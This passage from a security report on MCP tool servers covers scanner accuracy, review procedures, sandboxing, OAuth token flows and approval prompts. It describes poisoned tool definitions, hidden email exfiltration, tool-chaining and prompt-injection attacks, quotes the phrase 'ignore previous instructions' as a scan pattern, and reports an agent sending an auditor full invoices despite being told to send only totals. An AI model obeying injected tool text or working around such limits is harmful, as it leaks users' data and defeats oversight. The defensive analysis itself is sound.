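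The proof also covers only what is inside the sealed area. An attested weather server still gets its forecast from somewhere else, and an attested mail server may pass messages to an ordinary database that its operator can read. The program could also download new instructions after it starts, as the fake Lighter and Aster servers did. A reviewer would have to notice that the source code allows this.

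The Agentic AI Foundation describes a design that handles each tool call inside a sealed area and produces a signed record of which tools ran and how the policy decided each call. The user could check that record offline, supposedly without trusting the operator, but would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the sealed program. Trust in the chip can be misplaced. CoBrowser's server uses Intel's SGX, and in 2018 researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could extract the keys SGX relied on to sign its proofs. Someone with such a key could produce a convincing proof for a program that was not running in a sealed area.

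## Reviewing what a server does

After confirming who published a server and that the copy is intact, a reviewer still has to find out what the program does. A malicious server does harm because its author intended it to, while a vulnerable server has an honest author but contains a flaw that an outsider can exploit. Scanners often report both as "risk", which is unhelpful because vulnerable servers seem to be far more common than malicious ones, and an honest author can often fix a flaw.

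### Pattern matching

A pattern-matching scanner compares text with a list of known warning signs. In source code, the sign might be a call to `eval`, a function that runs text as a program. In a tool definition, it might be a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". These scans are fast and take little compute, but they can't determine whether a dangerous operation is the tool's advertised purpose. Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* examined 33 local servers and found 27 matches, six of which were genuine concerns. Eight matches were flagged as attacks on the model, but all came from ordinary instructions to call one function before another. Nine more came from a browser tool designed to take screenshots and run JavaScript.

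Attackers can also avoid the patterns by rewording their instructions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in its offline mode, which checks tool definitions against patterns and ignores the code. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so a flag was no evidence of tampering. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, and the scanner mcp-scan detected four of them.

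### Data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis traces outside input through a program to an operation where it could do harm, such as running a command or opening a file. If nothing checks the input on the way, the program probably has a flaw. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a chart server that passes its input straight to `eval`, so whoever controls the input can run code on the machine. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such paths and then tries to exploit them on a running copy of the server.

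This method works best for finding accidental flaws. It could easily miss the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied every email to the developer, because an email tool has to pass messages to a mail service and the developer's address was written into the code.

It can also miss flaws that arise only when a model uses two tools together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a file and the second to run the file. Neither tool's code calls the other, so an ordinary analysis finds no path between them. The researchers confirmed 19 such combinations in nine of the 100 servers they checked. When they used only the last tool in each combination, none of the 19 attacks worked.

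### Running the server in isolation

A reviewer can start the server on an isolated machine with invented files and passwords, call its tools, and record what it opens and where it sends data. Apiiro's test exposed a fake server for cryptocurrency traders this way soon after launch. Anyone who sent a test email through `postmark-mcp` and inspected the outgoing message would have seen the extra recipient.

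A test reveals only what the server does during that test. Malware can wait a week before acting or stay inactive when it detects an isolated machine. Some servers also need a paid account or a database before they do anything, which is why Zha and colleagues could not confirm some suspected flaws.

Automatic rules for judging the recorded activity can be useless if they were written for a different kind of program. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also tested a rule engine designed for ordinary server software. The engine flagged every session, harmless or not, because the normal activity of Anthropic's command-line agent triggered its rules.

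A reviewer can observe only a remote server's replies. Even an honest operator's live server can differ from its published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists different versions, added wrappers and the operator's own settings as reasons.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a tool's definition and its code together and judge whether they match. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about and reports it to an analytics service. The paper's program, DCIChecker, found mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. Most were less sinister than the weather example, and the largest group was tools whose code could not do everything their definitions described.

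A model asked to confirm that a tool's definition matches its code tends to miss small differences, while one asked to find a mismatch tends to see bad intentions where there are none. DCIChecker therefore makes both requests and uses a third to settle disagreements. The method is well suited to detecting undisclosed behaviour like that of `postmark-mcp`, but it can miss a poisoned definition because the definition may match the code.

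Models have often mistaken carelessness for malice. *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes an audit by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. VirusTotal first prompted the model to find vulnerabilities, but stopped after a few hundred repositories because the model reported so many. It then prompted the model to look only for signs of deliberate malice, and the model marked 1,408 repositories as likely malicious. Manual checks found security researchers' demonstrations and tiny practice projects with no security features, which the model had flagged because it treated such serious mistakes as deliberate.

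Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, measured how many of a model's vulnerability reports were confirmed on closer checking. Their Gemini-based agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 repositories, and a second, more critical pass with the same model kept just over 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 to Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 93, or 21%. More than half of the 438 made no sense in context. For example, the model reported that an attacker could change a database through a tool that already let its users change it. The researchers didn't check the 1,849 reports that Claude discarded, so they don't know how many real flaws it missed.

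Cisco says that models can miss subtle paths through a program and invent connections that don't exist, so it combines them with data-flow analysis. Zha and colleagues tested a similar combination, which they call SCAN-MCP. It finds the code behind each tool, cuts out the parts that the tool uses, and gives only those to a model. Fixed checks then discard poorly supported suspicions. The researchers ran SCAN-MCP and four other scanners on the same 100 servers and counted a report as confirmed only if a person could reproduce the effect on an isolated machine:

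| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (pattern rules) | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent's scanner, with a language model) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner (compares descriptions with code) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

When SCAN-MCP did not extract the relevant code, the share of its reports that were confirmed fell sharply, to 21%. When it did not discard weak suspicions, it found 44 more real flaws but also produced 325 more reports that nobody could confirm. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 real flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, so a second scanner can be worth running even if it is less accurate.

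Zha and colleagues were testing their own design and assumed that every server had an honest author, so the 83% does not measure how well SCAN-MCP would recognise malware. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) did test for malice, but in agent skills rather than servers. Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a language model added, it caught fewer of the malicious skills (85%) and flagged more of the harmless ones (40).

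The VirusTotal, *Hunt Them All* and SCAN-MCP tests used models from 2025. Current models are much better at reading code and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a reviewer should measure that on a small sample before relying on it.

### Human review

People did the final checking in most of these studies, but they can make mistakes. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites research in which many users had trouble identifying malicious servers. A trained reviewer with the source code should do better than a user looking at an installation page.

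A server's own code is often short enough for an experienced programmer to read in an afternoon. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a median of about 925 lines per server. That figure excludes the libraries a server loads, which can be many times larger and which few reviewers will read.

### The MCPZoo study

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable existing scanners are on MCPZoo, the largest collection of MCP servers for runtime testing. It contains 64,611 different servers, or 113,927 including duplicates. Many published servers don't start as downloaded because some software or setting is missing, so the researchers used AI agents to build each server and to diagnose and fix errors until it ran. They then checked that it answered real protocol requests. More than 37,288 servers passed and could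 be tested while running. The project's earlier release, described in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had just over ten thousand.

Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues judged this figure unreliable because fewer than half of the alerts in a sample they checked by hand were correct, and the scanners' results were clearly inconsistent with one another.

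A server with ten alerts has a real problem if just one is correct, so half or more of the servers could still have a problem. But a correct alert may concern a minor weakness, and it is usually no evidence that the server's author meant harm. The study shows that the 96.89% figure reflects how readily the scanners raise alerts much more than how dangerous the servers are. Chen and colleagues also opened a public service for looking up the risks of individual servers.

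In two studies of agent skills, scanners often disagreed about which skills to flag. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Even among the skills that no scanner flagged, the study's own reference check judged that about 24% deserved a flag, after weighting its sample. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 82% of flagged skills had a flag from only one of its three scanners. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. An antivirus engine, for example, looks for malware in bundled files and can pass a skill whose written instructions are dangerous. The study concludes that no single scanner should decide whether to allow a skill.

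### Why the surveys give different rates

Earlier surveys reported much lower rates than 96.89%, but each measured something different:

| Survey | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (June 2025) | 17,845 repositories | A model's suspicion of malice | 7.9% |
| Hasan and colleagues (June 2025) | 583 repositories | General vulnerabilities, by pattern rules | 7.2% |
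| Hasan and colleagues (June 2025) | A sample of 83 repositories | Tool poisoning, by mcp-scan | 5.5% |
| Li and Gao (October 2025) | Servers from four directories | Vulnerabilities in the code of tools | 1.2% to 4.4%, by directory |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 reports by a model | Flaws confirmed by hand | 4.1% of reports |
| Chen and colleagues (July 2026) | 64,611 servers | Risk alerts from existing scanners | 96.89% |

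The number of servers in a study's headline can be much larger than the number behind a result. Hasan and colleagues reported a study of 1,899 servers, but they ran the general scanner on 583 repositories and mcp-scan on 83. Their tool poisoning rate of 5.5% therefore represents about four or five of those 83 servers. Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings, but some links were dead, some led to the same code and some servers had no tools. They found 833 vulnerable servers in about 31,000 successful tool extractions, so dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate.

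Oliveira and Fiser reached their estimate of about 770 exploitable repositories by applying the share of reports that proved correct, 4.1%, to the number of repositories. This doesn't work because a repository can have several reports or none. Applying 4.1% to the roughly 15,000 reports left after the second pass gives about 610 flaws, probably in fewer than 610 repositories.

A scanner's measured precision also depends on what counts as a real vulnerability. Li and Gao used Semgrep and confirmed 37 of the 41 flagged servers they checked, a precision of 90%. Zha and colleagues could confirm only 19% of Semgrep's reports. Li and Gao had kept only the matches connected to a tool, and they accepted a match if input reached a dangerous operation unchecked. Zha and colleagues also required the attack to work. The scanner in Kraishan's registry census had a precision of 56% on hand-labelled findings.

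Finally, scanners use different thresholds for calling a server "risky". *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026), written by the operator of a scanner, reports that the scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band, although it covers much the same population as MCPZoo.

None of these surveys gives a good estimate of how many servers are malicious. VirusTotal's 7.9% is far too high, since it includes demonstrations and clumsy code. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious tool definitions, and most were deliberate demonstrations. But they searched using lists of suspicious words, so they would have missed a careful attacker.

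### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how common malicious servers are and how often the scanner flags harmless ones. Suppose that one server in 1,000 is malicious and that a scanner flags 96.89% of all servers. Out of 100,000 servers, 100 are malicious and the scanner flags 96,890. Even if it misses none of the malicious ones, the chance that a flagged server is malicious is:

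```
100 / 96,890 = 0.00103, or about 1 in 970
```

The chance that a server was malicious was 1 in 1,000 before the scan, so the flag barely changes the reviewer's estimate. If the scanner misses some malicious servers, a flagged server is even less likely to be malicious. Refusing every flagged server would keep the malicious ones out, but it would leave only about 3% of servers available.

A much better scanner would still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of malicious servers and flags only 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 servers, 100 of them malicious, it would flag 90 malicious servers and 999 harmless ones, so about one in 12 flagged servers would be malicious. A flag would justify a manual review, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the server's author.

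The starting rate can be very different for a particular server. In Apiiro's test, a repository from one malicious operation came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches. If one server in 20 from such a source is malicious, a flag from the better scanner is right about 83% of the time. Reviewers should therefore consider how they found a server before interpreting its scan. They should also give vulnerability alerts more attention than malice alerts, because vulnerabilities are more common.

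### A review procedure

For a local server, a reviewer can combine the methods as follows, after setting a time limit:

1. Write down the exact version and the package's hash, so that every finding refers to a known file.
2. Start the server on an isolated machine with invented files and passwords. Watch it for several minutes before calling any tool.
3. Save the complete tool definitions as the host receives them and read every word, including the descriptions of input fields.
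4. Call each tool with harmless test data, using test accounts for anything that sends, pays or deletes. Read the full results, and note every file the server opens and every address it contacts.
5. Run two scanners that use different methods. Turn each alert into a question that someone can answer, such as whether a caller's input can reach a particular command.
6. Ask a language model whether each definition matches its code, then ask separately where they differ. Give the model no tools or secrets, because the code may contain instructions aimed at it.
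7. Have a person read the start-up code, every network request, and every place where the server handles passwords or files. The same person should consider which tools are dangerous in combination.

The following findings decide what happens next:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model in a definition or result | Block |
| Data sent to an address that the tool doesn't need | Block |
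| Code downloaded and run at launch that the reviewer can't examine | Block |
| A serious flaw that the reviewer has reproduced | Block until the author fixes it |
| A scanner alert that nobody has reproduced or explained | Ask a person |
| A definition that doesn't match the code | Ask a person |
| A tool that runs commands, or a pair that can write a file and run it | Ask a person |
| Code too scrambled to read | Ask a person, and block if the author has no readable version |
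| A pattern match on something the tool openly offers | Record the reason and close |

The review stops at the first blocking finding. The reviewer can approve the server once they have called every tool and each alert has a written answer. If time runs out while a question is still open, the server stays unapproved. A scanner's score alone should never determine whether a server is approved or rejected.

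For a remote server, the reviewer can still read the tool definitions and call the tools with a test account, but usually can't inspect the code or observe the machine it runs on. Approval then has to depend mainly on who operates the server and how limited its access is.

The record should make clear what nobody examined. Schipper points out that a scanner may have found nothing because it never read the source, and that dashboards usually show this as a clean result. His own scanner labels such cases "insufficient evidence", and in September 2026 that applied to 1,944 servers. He also separates facts backed by a verifiable record, claims relayed from somebody else, and guesses based on patterns. A record for Example's mail server might look like this:

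```json
{
  "server": "com.example/mail",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "packageHash": "9f2c...",
  "definitionsHash": "b70e...",
  "reviewedOn": "2026-12-05",
  "reviewer": "A. Khan",
  "verified": ["package hash", "all 6 tools called"],
  "relayed": ["publisher's privacy policy"],
  "inferred": ["2 scanners, 4 alerts, all explained in notes"],
  "notExamined": ["third-party libraries"],
  "addressesContacted": ["mail.example.com"],
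  "decision": "approved for this version only"
}
```

The notes should explain why the reviewer dismissed each alert and give the versions of the scanners and the model. The next reviewer can then check the reasoning without repeating all the work. The record should also include the saved definitions, because the hash alone can show that they changed but not which words changed.

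## Limiting what a server can reach

A review can miss something, and an outsider can later exploit a flaw in an honest server. Whoever approves a server should therefore also limit how much harm it could do. There are three ways to do this:

- A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and secrets the program can touch on the machine.
- An access token limits what its holder can do in an online account.
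- The host's rules limit which tools the model may call and with which arguments, the values it fills in, such as an email's recipient.

Suppose a company wants to connect the local version of Example's mail server. The server has tools for searching, drafting, sending and deleting mail, and it contacts one machine, `mail.example.com`.

### The consent screen before launch

A host starts a local server by running a launch command. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, before a one-click set-up the host must show the full command, warn that the step is potentially dangerous, wait for explicit approval and let the user cancel. The guidance also recommends highlighting suspicious parts of the command, such as a request for administrator rights or an instruction to delete files.

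This screen can expose a command that is itself an attack, but it does little against a harmful package, because the command contains only the package's name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the script do anything its author wrote. The rule covers only one-click set-up, so users who paste a server's details into a settings file may never see the screen.

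### Sandboxing a local server

A common kind of sandbox is a container, which gives a program its own file system and network settings. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends making files read-only except in chosen folders, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and capping the use of processor, memory and disk. The container should not inherit the host machine's environment variables, which are settings that programs receive at launch and that often include passwords. For Example's server, the launch command might be:

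```
docker run -i --rm --read-only \
  --network mail-only \
  --env MAIL_TOKEN \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/outbox,dst=/outbox,readonly \
  example/mail@sha256:9f2c...
```

The server gets one secret (`MAIL_TOKEN`) and can read one folder (`outbox`). `mail-only` is a network that an administrator has already restricted to `mail.example.com`. Docker does not create that restriction by itself. The last line identifies the container image by its hash.

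Tool approvals don't stop malware that acts at launch, as in the fake Lighter and Aster servers, but the sandbox still restricts it. In this container, the malware could not download a second program from an unlisted address or find the browser's saved passwords. It could still read the mail token and the shared folder, and use both through the mail service. The sandbox protects users only if their host starts the server inside it, so it does not protect people who run a downloaded installer themselves, as FakeGit's victims did.

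In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested a sandbox built for tool servers. They wrote a server that steals a private key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

They then tried four servers from a public collection of attacks. The sandbox stopped two that secretly switched to a different web address. It did not stop a poisoned definition that told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server, because the payment was permitted. It also failed against a flaw that let outsiders manipulate a database, because the server needed access to that database. Of ten further servers from a security challenge, the sandbox stopped six and missed three, and the result for the tenth depended on which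 of its possible attacks was used. In this small sample, the sandbox stopped servers from reaching things they had no permission to reach, but did not prevent misuse of things they were allowed to reach.

The container installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so any code the package runs during installation has unrestricted network access. Installing the package in advance, in a separate container with no secrets, would reduce this risk.

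The sandbox barely slowed servers, adding less than half a second at startup and under a millisecond to a typical operation. The harder part is working out what to permit. Bühler and colleagues had a language model read the code of 296 popular servers and list what each one needs. By its count, 83% need the network, 80% read environment variables and 74% read files, so a sandbox that blocks all of these would break most servers.

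The lists were good first drafts, matching handwritten lists on 96.5% of individual permissions across 48 servers. The paper also reports that developers found 80.9% of the lists correct, but there were only 21 verdicts because most of the 96 developers asked did not reply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new ability. That is fair, though a mail server that contacts one machine is easy to configure.

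### How a host gets a token for a remote server

The company cannot sandbox a remote server, so the main technical limit is the access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a host obtains one under the current specification. For a remote version of Example's server at `mcp.example.com`, it works like this:

1. The host contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and points to a file that identifies its authorization server, the service that logs users in and issues tokens. The refusal can also list the scopes that the host needs.
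2. The host fetches the authorization server's description of itself, which includes an identifier called the issuer. If that differs from the issuer the host was looking for, the host must discard the description.
3. The host identifies itself to the authorization server.
4. The host records the issuer and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the scopes, the address of the tool server and a fingerprint of a one-time secret.
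5. The user logs in and agrees on a consent page. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a temporary code and, ideally, its issuer.
6. The host checks the issuer, then exchanges the code and the one-time secret for an access token. It repeats the tool server's address, so that the token is valid for that server alone.
7. The host attaches the token to every request. The tool server must check that the token was issued for it.

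This process is optional in the protocol, so a remote server may require no login. Local servers that communicate over `stdio` should not use it. They take their credentials from environment variables, as Example's server does with `MAIL_TOKEN`. No consent page appears, so whoever creates the credential has to choose narrow permissions.

For step 3, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends first using details that the host's maker has registered in advance. If there are none, the host should give the web address of a file on its maker's domain that lists the host's name and the addresses the browser may return to. The specification still allows an older method, which lets any program register itself automatically, but now discourages it.

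The file proves who controls the domain, but not which program is waiting on the user's machine. A malicious local program can present a well-known host's file and collect the authorization code, while the user sees the familiar name on the consent page. The authorization server must therefore display the return address clearly, and should add a warning if that address is on the user's machine. Users should agree only if they have just started a connection themselves.

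The issuer check in step 6 prevents a mix-up attack, in which a host sends one authorization server's code to another. DeCock explains in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* that the attack begins when a user starts logging in at an authorization server controlled by the attacker. That server quietly redirects the browser to an honest one, where the user approves access. The host still treats the login as belonging to the attacker's server, so it sends the honest server's code there. The risk is greater with MCP than with most software because one host may use dozens of authorization servers.

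If the honest server includes its issuer with the code, the host notices the mismatch and stops. But the specification only recommends including the issuer. A host may continue without it unless the server has announced that it always sends one. The Model Context Protocol project expects to require the issuer in a future version.

A malicious tool server could also use this process to reach other networks through the host. During steps 1 and 2, the host fetches addresses that the tool server supplies. If the host runs on a company's servers, these addresses could point to machines inside the company's network. The guidance recommends that such hosts refuse private addresses.

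### Scopes that grow during use

A host should start with few scopes and ask for more when it needs them. If the user first searches their mail, the token might carry only `mail:read`. When the model later tries to send a message, the server should refuse with a response like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="mail:send"
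```

The host then goes back to the authorization server and asks for `mail:read` and `mail:send` together, so that it doesn't lose the permission it already had. Tokens therefore tend to accumulate permissions. If a user once allowed the model to delete a message, the token may be able to delete messages for as long as the connection lasts. The connection can last a long time, because many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which the host can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that agents may keep working long after the user first interacts with them.

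Whether a host starts with narrow access also depends on the server's author. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the host requests every scope the server advertises. Common mistakes, according to the guidance, include advertising every possible scope and using catch-all scopes such as `full-access`. An approver can detect both by connecting a test account and reading the consent page.

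### The confused deputy and token passthrough

Many remote servers are proxies, standing between the host and another company's service. Suppose a start-up runs a proxy for Example's mail. The host holds one token for the proxy, and the proxy holds another for Example's mail service. The scopes on the proxy's token determine what a dishonest start-up could do to the user's mail, so those are the scopes to keep narrow.

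In a confused deputy attack, a program with legitimate access is tricked into using it for the wrong person. The attack on a proxy is possible only if all of the following are true:

- The proxy uses one fixed identity with Example's authorization server, whichever host is connecting.
- Any host can register itself with the proxy automatically.
- Example's authorization server leaves a cookie in the user's browser to remember that the user has agreed to the proxy.
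- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each new host.

An attacker registers a fake host whose return address leads to the attacker, and sends the user a link. Example's authorization server skips its consent page because of the cookie. The login completes, and the proxy sends the attacker a code that can be exchanged for a token.

To prevent this, the proxy must keep a list of the hosts that each user has approved. Before it forwards a new host to Example, it must show its own consent page with the host's name, the scopes and the return address. It must also reject any return address that does not exactly match the registered one. An approver can test the consent page by connecting two different hosts from the same browser. If the second connects without a consent page from the proxy, the proxy's operator should explain why.

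Token passthrough is a mistake in which a server accepts a token issued for another service or forwards the host's token to the service behind it. If a server doesn't check which service a token was issued for, a thief who steals a token from one service can use it at another, and the requests may appear in the second service's logs under the wrong program. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires servers to reject tokens issued for anyone else and forbids them to forward the host's token. A proxy has to obtain its own token for the service behind it.

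A reviewer can test the first half of this rule by sending the server a token issued to a test account for a different service. A correct server rejects it with status 401. The token should not give access to anything valuable, because a malicious server could keep it.

Even when a token is handled correctly, it doesn't control the content of a call. A scope can allow payments or emails, but the specification has no way to limit the payment amount or the email's recipients. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) summarizes this as "scopes are not policy". Tigera sells software that enforces such limits, but the point is correct.

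### Why a "read-only" label proves nothing

A tool definition can include annotations about the tool's behaviour. One of them, `readOnlyHint`, indicates that the tool changes nothing. Others indicate whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a server leaves them out, the host should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and deals with outside parties.

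The server's author writes these labels, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. A server can claim to be read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts often use the label to decide whether to skip a confirmation prompt, so a host that trusts it would let a malicious server turn off its own prompts. A label that makes the host more cautious is safer to trust, because a server gains little by falsely calling its tool destructive.

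A truthful label can also mislead. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing on the user's machine, but a manipulated model can put a secret into the address it requests. The post describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A mail server alone has all three. Other servers may create the combination only when a user connects several at once, which a label on one tool can't show.

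### How carefully people read approval prompts

Many hosts leave the final decision on a tool call to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

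The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for its alternative, auto mode, in which a model reviews each call. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents for *Options, Not Clicks*. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105, including 80 in which approval was automatic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines rather than trust.

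Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each to judge six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
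| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the worst prompt did much better here than the prompts in Anthropic's experiment, probably because half of the requests were unsafe and the volunteers' only job was to judge them. Real users rarely see a dangerous request, and when they do, they are in the middle of other work, so 24% is probably optimistic.

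Permission prompts are also becoming less common. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In a separate test with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% after improvements. An approver who relies on users to catch a bad tool call should first check that the host will show them a prompt.

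### Rules for tools and arguments

A host can enforce rules without asking anyone for approval. The simplest kind is a list of permitted tools, like the one in Metere's attested admission. Rules on arguments are more precise, since the same tool can be safe with one recipient and harmful with another. OX Security's test showed that "Always Allow" doesn't restrict arguments, so for email it would cover every later message, with any recipient or attachment.

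Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers narrower choices, such as always allowing attachments from one folder to be sent to one person. They replayed 50 real work sessions with 1,435 tool calls, of which 291 went beyond what the user had approved, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. "Always Allow" caught none of these, auto mode caught six and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers defined the boundaries it was designed to detect, whereas auto mode is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves. ConLeash also took almost five seconds per call to classify the arguments with a language model, although storing earlier results could shorten this.

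Most other tests of such rules use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while text in its emails or files tries to hijack it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports results for Progent, a system that checks each call's tool and arguments against fixed rules. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results of some simpler defences:

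| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent's rules on tools and arguments | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | 76.3%, down from 79.4% |
| A model picks the tools before the task starts | 6.5% | 69.7%, against 67.1% undefended |
| A classifier looks for hijacking attempts | 7.9% | 42.1%, against 67.1% undefended |
| The agent's input repeats the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9%, against 67.1% undefended |

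Progent's rules and the restricted tool list stopped most attacks while reducing useful work little or not at all. Agents under attack completed more of their tasks with Progent's rules (61.3%) than without them (54.0%), presumably because the attacks no longer diverted them. The classifier stopped about as many attacks as the restricted tool list but made the agent much less useful. All of these results come from versions of GPT-4o, which is now old, so attacks would probably succeed less often against current models without defenses.

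*Bounded Agents* (2026) made the test harder by forcing the attacker's call into the agent's actions, as if the model were fully under the attacker's control. Its rules still stopped all but 18 of the 609 attacks.

Attacks that get past good rules tend to use what the rules permit. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written company policies into rules and stopped almost every forbidden call, but some injected payments still went through to the user's existing payees, and one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that is told to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and sends the auditor that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem. A monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from cut such unsafe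 actions from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

None of the AgentDojo tests involved a malicious server, and Li and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious servers. Rules in the host check what the model asks a server to do, which may differ from what the server does.

### An email server under all three limits

For Example's local mail server, the company has already set up the sandbox. It creates a token that can read, draft and send mail but not delete it. It then writes rules for the host, shown here in a simplified format:

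```json
{
  "search_messages": "allow",
  "create_draft": "allow",
  "send_message": {
    "to": ["*@example.com"],
    "cc": ["*@example.com"],
    "bcc": [],
    "otherwise": "block"
  },
  "delete_message": "block"
}
```

The model can now send mail to addresses at `example.com`, without blind copies. The limits would work as follows:

| What happens | Sandbox | Token | Host's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
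| Malware at launch looks for saved passwords | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| An email tells the model to delete everything | No effect | Stops it | Stop it |
| The server's own code tries to delete everything | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| A poisoned definition makes the model add a blind copy | No effect | No effect | Stop it |
| The server's own code adds a blind copy | No effect | No effect | No effect |
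| The model sends confidential figures to a colleague | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A hidden blind copy is hard to stop because it looks like ordinary use. The token allows sending, and the message goes to `mail.example.com`, which is on the network allowlist. Only a rule on recipients can distinguish it from a legitimate email, and that rule has to apply where the extra recipient is visible.

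The host can check a recipient that the model adds, because it appears in the call's arguments. But if the server adds one afterwards, as `postmark-mcp` did, the arguments contain only the permitted recipient. The company then needs to apply the same rule in the mail service or in a gateway that reads outgoing messages, and the rule there must cover blind copies as well as visible addresses. Many business mail systems let an administrator block or hold messages by recipient.

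A company that can't set such a rule could let the server write drafts but not send them, if its mail service has a scope for drafts alone. A person would check all the recipient fields and then send each message from the normal mail program. This is slower, and people will check less carefully as the drafts pile up, but the server's code can't send anything by itself.

Even with a strict rule on recipients, the operator of a remote mail server receives the text of every message the model submits for sending and can store a copy without emailing anyone. The company can keep confidential material away from the model while that server is connected, or choose an operator that already holds the company's mail.

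## Noticing changes after approval and withdrawing a server

A review covers a server only as it was at the time. Afterwards, the author can release a new version, one of the server's dependencies can change, and the operator of a remote server can replace its code without a release. The `postmark-mcp` rug pull was a change of this kind. Whoever approves servers therefore needs a way to notice changes and a way to withdraw a server that turns out to be harmful.

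### A census of the registry

Kraishan's September 2026 census examined weaknesses in servers' code and changes between their versions. It covers all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August, with 72,606 version records. Source code was available for 14,353 of the servers, and a scanner searched it for eight kinds of weakness using 31 text patterns. Kraishan then labelled 414 items by hand: 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing.

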